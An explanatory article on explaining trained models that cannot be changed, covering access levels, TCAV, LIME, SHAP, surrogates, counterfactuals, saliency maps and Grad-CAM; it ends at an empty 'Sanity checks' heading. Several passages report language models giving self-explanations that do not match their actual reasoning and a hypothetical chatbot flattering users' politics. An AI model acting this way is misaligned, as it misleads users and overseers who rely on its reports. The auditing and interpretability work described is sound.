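# Explaining a Trained Model That Cannot Be Changed: Post-hoc Methods and Concept Testing

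## What can be examined when a model cannot be changed

A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Even the people who train a large model often cannot say why a given input leads to a given answer. Researchers in interpretability try to find out why. Much of their work involves post-hoc explanation, which means accounting for a model's behaviour after training, without altering the model. This matters most to people who use an inherited model, which is a trained model whose weights (the numbers set by training) and architecture (the layout of its parts) they cannot change.

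Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, discussed this problem in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She asked how you can explain the behaviour of a model that somebody else handed you and that "you can't change", well enough to use it safely. The question mattered in practice because organisations had already built models and put them to important uses without considering interpretability, and Google had plenty of them. Kim's answer to anyone who proposed building a more understandable replacement for each one was "good luck with that". She wants only enough understanding to use the model safely, just as you can use a chain saw without knowing how it works if the manual explains how to avoid cutting your fingers.

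Kim's answer is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a concept that people recognise, such as stripes, affects a network's predictions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, says that users can either use only models that are interpretable by design or analyse an ordinary model afterwards. It grants that interpretable design is simpler because the explanation comes with the model, but switching may be a burden for users who already have a model that performs well. In *Ask a Techspert* (Åkerman, 2020), Kim described the same choice and added that feeding inputs to a finished model can show how it generally decides without showing how it treats a specific input.

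This argument rests on circumstances, so it shows only that people will need post-hoc explanations, not that the explanations will be good. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead.

### Why the weights stay fixed

A model that cannot be changed often belongs to somebody else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating failures of AI systems, describes the typical case, in which an enterprise deploys a third party's model and has the logs, prompts and records of the model's tool calls, but not the weights or training data.

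Cost is another obstacle, at least for the largest models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs behind its released models. A small image classifier costs far less to train, and the obstacle there is more likely to be a lack of access to the data.

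Even developers who release their weights tend to withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, lists training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further, but cannot repeat the original training with one thing changed.

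Regulation can also restrict changes to a model. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that in the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new marketing submission before a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, but the federal regulations behind this requirement are. Alternatively, the manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, with the methods for testing them and an assessment of their risks, and FDA can authorise that plan along with the device. The August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps this arrangement. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the document, agency staff stressed that such a plan is optional and covers only the version of the device with which FDA authorised it. These rules apply to the manufacturer. A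 hospital that suspects a fault in its scan-reading software can test the software, report the fault or stop using the product, but it cannot retrain the model.

Even a user who can change a model's weights may have reason not to. Retraining produces a different model, and explaining the new model does not explain why the old one got a diagnosis wrong.

### The parts of a small network

An analyst's remaining options depend on which parts of the model they can access. A small network that sorts photographs into zebras and horses illustrates these parts. The network receives each photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums and setting any negative result to zero. The multipliers in those sums are the weights. The list that a layer produces for one photograph is that layer's activation.

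Suppose the last layer before the output produces only two numbers, and for one photograph they are (2, 1). From these the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit:

- zebra: 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5
- horse: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4

A final step turns the logits into probabilities, here about 73% for zebra and 27% for horse.

Raising the first activation value from 2 to 2.1 raises the zebra logit from 5 to 5.3, a change three times as large. Raising the second value by 0.1 instead lowers the logit to 4.9. These two rates of change, (3, −1), are the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activation. In this toy model, that gradient is the same for every photograph because only a weighted sum separates the layer from the logit. For an earlier layer, the gradient can differ between photographs because more of those zeroing steps lie between the layer and the logit. The gradient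 can also be computed with respect to the pixels.

An analyst can also train a linear classifier, a much simpler model, on the activations. It computes one weighted sum and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold, which draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. If the first of two activations is above 1 for striped photographs and below 1 for plain ones, the classifier will find a boundary near 1, and the vector at right angles to it, (1, 0), points towards stripes. TCAV gets its concept vectors this way, then counts how often a class's logit rises when the activations move in a concept vector's direction.

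Kim and colleagues write the model as two functions joined at a chosen layer $l$. The function $f_l$ maps the input to the layer's activation, and $h_{l,k}$ maps that activation to the logit for class $k$. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs sees $x$ and $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$, while someone with access to the model's internals can also work with the activation $f_l(x)$.

### What remains possible, by level of access

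An inherited model's weights, architecture and training history are fixed. An analyst may still be able to give it new inputs, read its activations and gradients, or overwrite an activation partway through a run and observe the effect on the output. The overwrite affects only that run. The analyst can also train a separate explainer without changing the inherited model. The explainer might be a simple model that imitates the inherited model's answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the inherited model's activations.

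Two papers sort such permissions into levels for outside evaluators of AI systems: *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The table draws on both, but splits the levels more finely where the difference determines whether a concept test is possible. Each of the first four rows includes the permissions in the rows above it.

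| Access | What the analyst can do | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, answers only | Send inputs and read labels or text | Test sets; changing an input and comparing answers; training an imitator |
| Queries with scores | Also read logits or probabilities | The same, with graded effects in place of flipped answers |
| Reading activations | Also record what each layer produces | Probes; learning concept vectors, but not TCAV scores |
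| Full internal access | Also read gradients and alter activations during a run | Gradient-based explanations; TCAV; interventions on activations |
| Changing weights | Train the model further | Searching for dormant abilities (closed to the user of an inherited model) |
| Documents and data | Read training data, code and earlier test results | Tracing a fault to its source |

The usual labels for these levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but "grey-box" is of little use without a definition. Charnock and colleagues count reading activations, and even further training on custom data, as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term for logs and prompts and expressly excludes the model's internals. A company with "grey-box access" could therefore train a probe only under the first definition. Safer terms are query access, meaning inputs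 and outputs only, and internal access, meaning activations and gradients with the weights unchanged.

An analyst can examine a model's internals without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which the analyst runs procedures on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This access would be enough for explaining an inherited model.

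Queries show what a model does on the inputs tested, but they give much weaker evidence about why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum any audit should have, because they work on any model, require little technical knowledge of its design, and test the whole system as it would behave in practice. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues had pointed out that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. They give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Queries can only provide examples of conversations in which it did or did not. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that this kind of flattery will not occur, though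 not conclusive, because the model might hold the information in a form that the classifier missed.

### Two senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box for two unrelated reasons, and TCAV helps with only one of them.

Sometimes they mean that the model is too complex to follow, even if nothing about it is hidden. Quanta Magazine uses the phrase this way, describing what a network has learned as spread across many layers of artificial neurons, each with hundreds or thousands of connections. Kim recalls in the interview that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers such models highly interpretable already, since anyone can look up the value at every node. She replies that people do not think in such values. A layer 14 positions wide and 14 high, with 512 channels, produces 100,352 numbers for a single image, and printing them out does not explain the model.

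In the literature on audits, a black box is a system whose owner does not disclose how it works, regardless of its complexity. A lender's three-line scoring formula is a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret, and stops being one once someone publishes it.

TCAV, a method that addresses model complexity, requires access to a model's internals. In slides titled *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, Kim lists its starting materials as example images, a trained network, and the network's "internal tensors", meaning its activations. TCAV also needs gradients, or at least permission to slightly change an activation and rerun the rest of the network. So when Kim speaks of a model "you can't change", the user may look inside the model but may not alter it. A customer who can reach a model only through a supplier's query interface cannot run TCAV on it.

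*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the field on 3 December 2026, and that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. An analyst who insists on internal access can therefore study models about three months behind the best, but needs the developer's permission to study the best model.

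### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

Kim's slides show two photographs, one that a network has labelled "cash machine" and one it has labelled "sliding door". A local explanation would cover why one of these photographs got its label, including whether the person in the frame, the person's glasses or a piece of paper made the difference. It would be true of that input and perhaps of others close to it. Finding out whether the same thing holds for all the network's cash-machine predictions requires a global explanation, which covers a whole class.

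Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one. Kim and colleagues point out that local methods can give contradictory explanations for two inputs of the same class. They also imagine two photographs of cats, each with a saliency map, a picture that marks every pixel by its importance to the prediction. The ears are brighter in one map than in the other. The maps do not show how important ears are to the class "cat" as a whole, so somebody would have to go through them one by one and form an impression. A global figure, in turn, may not explain a single prediction, since a concept that matters for most zebras may have played no part in classifying a particular one. A patient who wants to know the reason for one diagnosis therefore needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to keep the software needs a global one.

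An explanation can be convincing and wrong. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how believable people find it. Åkerman quotes Kim's warning that "Humans read what they want to read." Casper and colleagues cite research in which adversaries exploited explanation methods to produce misleading accounts of harmful decisions. They also cite work finding that the reasons language models give for their own decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind them.

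An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a reader's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a saliency map correctly. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture. In one training set the word always named the object, and in others random words replaced some or all of the correct ones. A network could therefore learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers checked whether each network stayed accurate on photographs without captions. Then they showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how much the model had relied on the picture and on the caption. Their answers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The share marked "very confident" was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

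The study used one artificial dataset and two kinds of saliency map, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. The result on confidence would still be a problem for any method, because if people feel equally sure of true and false readings, their feeling that an explanation makes sense is not evidence for it.

Evidence for an explanation has to come from the model. One check that Kim and colleagues describe is to turn the explanation into an input and see how the network responds. Suppose an explanation attributes the cash-machine label to the person standing in front of the machine. If it is right, covering the person and running the photograph again should lower the cash-machine logit. If the logit doesn't fall, that is evidence against the explanation, however sensible it sounded.

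## Explaining predictions from inputs and outputs alone

Covering the person in front of the cash machine and running the photograph through the model again requires only query access, but it tests just one suspicion about one photograph. The methods in this section make many such changes to an input, record the model's output for each, and work out which parts of the input mattered.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the inherited model's behaviour around that input:

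1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing random selections of parts. LIME deletes words and paints patches grey.
3. Send each variant to the model and record the probability it gives the class in question, or just 1 or 0 if the interface returns only labels.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original.
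5. Pick the few parts that best predict the recorded answers, and fit a weighted sum of those parts.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a model that has diagnosed flu, they might show sneezing and headache counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

Write $x$ for the original input, $z$ for a variant, and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros recording which parts $z$ keeps. If $f$ is the inherited model and $g$ the simple one, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

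$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum adds the simple model's squared errors, each multiplied by a closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a variant at distance 0.25 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts in the explanation. Finding the best few parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.

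To check LIME's explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to logistic regressions and decision trees whose workings they already knew, and which used at most ten words of any review. The explanations included over 90% of the words that mattered. But these models were much simpler than the ones people usually need to explain, and a short list of words could fully explain their predictions.

LIME can also expose a fault that test accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on the test set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

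Another test used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions twice, so some of the change may come from seeing the photographs again.

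LIME works well for snow because snow fills patches of the image that LIME can paint grey. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no particular patch causes the prediction, and the analyst would have to edit the concept itself, as a later section describes. A weighted sum also handles a phrase like "not bad" poorly, because the effect of each word depends on the other. The analyst can at least measure how well the simple model matches the real one on the variants and report the result with the explanation.

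### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's user must choose the distance measure and $\sigma$, with little theory to guide the choice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to a team's earnings, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The paper's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

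Suppose a model outputs 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. The credit each feature earns depends on the order:

- A first, then B: A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.4
- B first, then A: B adds 0.1 and A adds 0.6

Averaging gives A 0.45 and B 0.25. Together they make 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither. For $n$ features, the general formula is

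$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature one number so that the numbers account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to make that feature contribute more. Computing the values exactly is rarely practical, since 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights. It gives more weight to variants that keep nearly all the features or nearly none, while LIME gives more weight only to those close to the original.

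One score per feature can still hide the effect of combining features. In the example, A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.3 equally, and a reader cannot tell from the resulting scores of 0.45 and 0.25 that it exists. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) looks for such combinations by fitting a set of decision trees to a language model's outputs on partly masked inputs. Explanations that included combinations reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than those that scored features one at a time.

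The uniqueness proof shows how to divide the output given the values $v(S)$, but not how to get those values from a model that cannot accept an input with a feature missing. The impossibility results in the next section also apply to SHAP.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

To "remove" a feature, an analyst has to replace its value. The standard version of SHAP draws the replacement from other examples without regard to the features that remain. For a loan applicant who has worked for 35 years, removing age could produce a 19-year-old with 35 years of work experience. The training data included no such person, so the model's prediction could be almost anything, and SHAP uses that prediction to compute the explanation.

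Images have the same problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels pictures as "dog" when they contain many random black pixels. If the analyst removes pixels by blacking them out, the explanation for a real photograph of a dog will partly reflect the classifier's response to black pixels.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured the resulting errors on artificial data with a known correct explanation. The data had 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In 99% of the examples, all 20 features were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation had to rank those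 five features highest. Standard Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The paper attributes the errors to the replacement values, which created new outliers.

This test was hard for the standard method because only the relationships between features distinguished an outlier. Real data are often less extreme, but the analyst usually has no right answer to compare them with, so cannot measure the method's error rate.

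Frye and colleagues address this problem by choosing replacements that fit the features still present. One version trains a generative model to fill in the missing features realistically. Another trains a model to predict $v(S)$ directly from an incomplete input, which is more stable but less flexible. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead restricts the calculation to inputs that resemble the data. These methods leave the inherited model unchanged, but the analyst needs a good supply of realistic examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training a model on masked text from the start, which the user of an inherited model cannot do.

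Realistic replacements also change what the values mean. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcode, and postcode predicts income. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected output, so the realistic version gives postcode some credit. This is useful to someone asking whether decisions vary with postcode, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether the model used the postcode.

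Frye and colleagues also warn that a model's owner can make standard Shapley explanations misleading.

### Baselines and random samples

Even when the replacement values are realistic, the explanation depends on which ones are used. Lundberg and Lee show that for a model that adds up weighted, independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for each £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns £40,000. The SHAP value for income is +0.10 if the comparison group earns £30,000 on average, and −0.10 if it earns £50,000. Both values are correct, so an explanation should include the comparison group.

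LIME's explanations also depend on the baseline, the reference value that replaces removed parts of the input. *GLIME* (2023) compared explanations computed with different baselines. Agreement on the most important feature stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Taking more samples would not fix this, because explanations with different baselines measure the effects of different changes to the input.

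Drawing more samples does make LIME's explanations more consistent. LIME draws new variants each time, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on breast cancer data. Repeated explanations of one prediction selected features in different orders, even among the top three. It is hard to tell in advance how many samples will be enough. Queries to a large model take up most of LIME's running time, which tempts people to make fewer. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that this makes the inconsistency worse, and proposes a Bayesian version of LIME that can draw on prior knowledge as well as the samples.

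Another option is to use real training examples near the input instead of drawing samples at random. *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that this gives stable explanations but may describe the model badly where examples are scarce. It also requires access to the training data. The simplest precaution is to repeat the explanation and check which parts stay the same. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) provides measures for this comparison. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since every run may share the same unrealistic replacements.

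### Global surrogates

LIME's simple model approximates the inherited model only near one input. A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the inherited model across all inputs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, as the surrogate. The algorithm estimates what typical inputs look like, generates new ones, and trains the tree on the inherited model's outputs. At each branch, it generates more inputs that reach that branch, so that questions deep in the tree are based on more than a handful of examples.

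The usual measure of success is the share of test inputs $X$ on which the tree $T$ and the model $f$ give the same answer:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[T(x)=f(x)]$$

For a program that drives a simulated car up a hill, Bastani and colleagues' tree agreed with the original on 81.3% of inputs, compared with 78.6% for a tree from a standard algorithm. Even the better tree disagreed with the program on almost one input in five. Agreement with a model is different from accuracy. On prostate cancer data, a random forest scored 0.749 out of 1 against the true outcomes, while the tree scored 0.900 against the forest. The tree copied many of the forest's mistakes, which it should do if it is meant to explain the forest.

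A bigger tree can match the model more closely but is harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes covering only part of the input space, where a simple surrogate may be accurate enough. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that the accuracy of global surrogates, which cover the whole input space, differed by up to 13.5% between subgroups, so an analyst should report the agreement rate for each group that matters.

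The trees also vary from run to run because each run draws different samples. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and compared them node by node. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes matched when each estimate used 2,000 samples, and 67% matched when it used 20,000. For an older method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

Even a surrogate that always agrees with the model may reach its answers for different reasons. For example, a lender's model might reject people by postcode in a city where nearly all poor applicants live in the same few postcodes. A decision tree that uses only income would agree with the model almost every time and make it look like an ordinary affordability check. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on answers external fidelity and agreement on how to reach them internal fidelity.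 One test of internal fidelity compares the two models' rankings of feature importance, but methods such as SHAP, which produce those rankings, introduce their own errors. An analyst who can query the model can also submit applications from well-paid people in the rejected postcodes. If the model rejects them, the tree's explanation is wrong.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how the model works than about what would have changed its answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whom a lender refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of this kind, and ideally it describes the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an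 altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the original input $x$. Raising $\lambda$ forces the output closer to $y'$. Wachter and colleagues searched using gradients, but someone who can only query the model can try altered inputs one after another.

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is easy to check, because the analyst can submit the altered input and see whether the decision changes. It is much harder to establish whether a smaller change would also have changed the decision, and the answer depends on how the analyst measures distance.

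Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39, and a prediction slightly above the mean, and the researchers searched for the smallest changes that would bring the prediction down to the mean. When they measured distance by squared differences, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When they adjusted for how much each feature normally varies, the search left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the first measure produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

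The same experiment revealed racial bias. For both Black students in the published examples, the counterfactual included changing their race to white, so the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because it describes only one of many changes that could lead to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals. Their method also treats features as independent, so an applicant who follows the advice by changing jobs may alter other features and get an unexpected result.

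### Language models behind an interface

Suppliers of closed language models usually charge for each query, and LIME and SHAP need many queries. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical LIME explanation takes 1,000 queries. Explaining the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for 50 examples would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100.

One method explains a cheaper model in place of an expensive one. It first tests, on a sample of inputs, whether the cheaper model's explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the expensive model as the expensive model's own. Then, for each new input, it uses the cheaper model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. This cut costs by 88.2% and kept over 90% of the fidelity. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the closed model once, to get its response, and computes the attributions on a smaller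 open model. Such attributions may be true only of the smaller model unless someone tests them against the closed one.

Researchers can also reduce the amount of calculation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to language models that judged financial records. Sampling four orderings of 21 features took about 440 model calls per case, compared with about 2,205 for Kernel SHAP. At that rate, the study's 250 loan cases would still take about 110,000 calls. For longer texts, *Shapley in Context* (2026) suggests grouping features and scoring each group as a unit.

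A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so Shapley values don't carry over directly, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out. If the query with both features in the earlier example returned 0.8 instead of 0.9, A's value would fall from 0.45 to 0.40 and B's from 0.25 to 0.20, even though the model hadn't changed.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, tested how faithful explanations are when the analyst sees only text. They gave models a list of facts, asked for a short biography, and had each explanation method pick the facts behind a given sentence. They then ran the model again with only those facts, and then without them. A separate language model scored how well each new biography supported the original sentence. The faithfulness gap is the first score minus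 the second, so a larger gap indicates a more faithful explanation.

| How the facts were chosen | Gap on Llama 3.1 8B | Gap on Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| By matching words | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| By the model itself | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| By a trained surrogate | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| By LIME, using text only | 0.13 | 0.25 |

LIME did well on both models, using 1,000 queries per prompt. The trained surrogate did almost as well. It needs 20,000 queries up front but none for each explanation, so it uses fewer queries than LIME in total when explaining more than 20 prompts. Access to Llama's word probabilities raised LIME's gap only slightly, to 0.15.

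All these gaps are modest. On Llama, the support score was 0.66 when the researchers kept only the facts LIME picked, and 0.53 when they removed those facts. Rezaee and colleagues think models can fill in missing facts from what they learned in training. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemma's account of its own output ranked first in this table, but its gap was negative when the researchers scored similarity of meaning instead.

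Asking a model to explain its own predictions is easy, so it matters how often the explanations are right. AlMarri and colleagues asked four models whether each financial feature would push their predictions up, down or neither way, and compared the answers with the models' SHAP values. The best model's answers matched 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the SHAP values, since the researchers used few feature orderings and background examples to estimate them. They suspect that the models base their answers on the features' names, and suggest replacing names like "profit" with neutral labels.

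Counterfactuals offer a cleaner test because they can be checked without relying on SHAP. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) built three datasets small enough to run every possible input through each of seven models, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each decision. When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that altered the decision but changed the record much more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum for every feature in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often changed too little. On income data, the share of counterfactuals that altered the decision fell from 97% to 36%. A user can catch counterfactuals that don't alter the decision by submitting each altered record in a new conversation, which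 takes one query.

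## Explaining predictions from gradients

LIME queries the model again for every altered input. An analyst with access to the model's internals can instead calculate the gradient of a class's logit with respect to all the pixels at once. This calculation, called backpropagation, starts at the logit and works backwards through the layers. Developers use the same procedure in training, but here the weights don't change.

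### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a picture. Close to a photograph $x_0$, the logit $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$S_c(x)\approx S_c(x_0)+w^\top(x-x_0),\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each number in $w$ is the rate at which the logit changes with one pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, and the saliency map gives it the largest of the three rates, ignoring their signs. Changing a pixel that is bright in the map would therefore move the logit a lot, up or down.

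Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. So the maps carry information about where objects are, but this doesn't show what the network relied on, since a map can highlight a zebra even if the network recognised it by the grass.

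Raw gradient maps look speckled, and researchers have tried several ways to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU, which gives crisp outlines.

### Integrated gradients

Suppose a model computes $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ and the input is $x=2$. The output is 1, and small changes to $x$ leave it at 1, so the gradient is 0. A saliency map would mark $x$ as irrelevant, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. The same thing can happen when a network has more than enough evidence for a class.

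Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function, written slightly differently, to motivate a method called integrated gradients. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$ to represent the absence of information, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

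With a baseline of 0, the path to $x=2$ passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope of $f$ is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, then 0, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, the analyst approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness:

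$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

In the example, the attribution is $f(2)-f(0)=1$. A baseline of 1.5 would give an attribution of 0, because the output there is already 1. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, because the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero. With a black baseline, a zebra's black stripes score zero no matter how much the network relies on them.

Shapley values are also complete, but they can divide the same total differently. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

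### Grad-CAM

A single pixel means little to a person, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a network's last convolutional layer instead. The activation there is a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel tends to respond to one kind of pattern, such as an object part, and its grid records where in the image the pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit $y^c$ over each channel $A^k$ to get a weight for that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

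$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activations are 4 and 1 has a weighted sum of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where they are 0 and 3 has a sum of −0.6, which becomes 0. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 positions for the networks in the paper, so it can show that the cat mattered but not whether the stripes on its coat did.

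An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained, which in one comparison raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM does not change the network, so it suits an inherited model. It also located objects slightly better in that comparison, with a localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients.

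### Sanity checks

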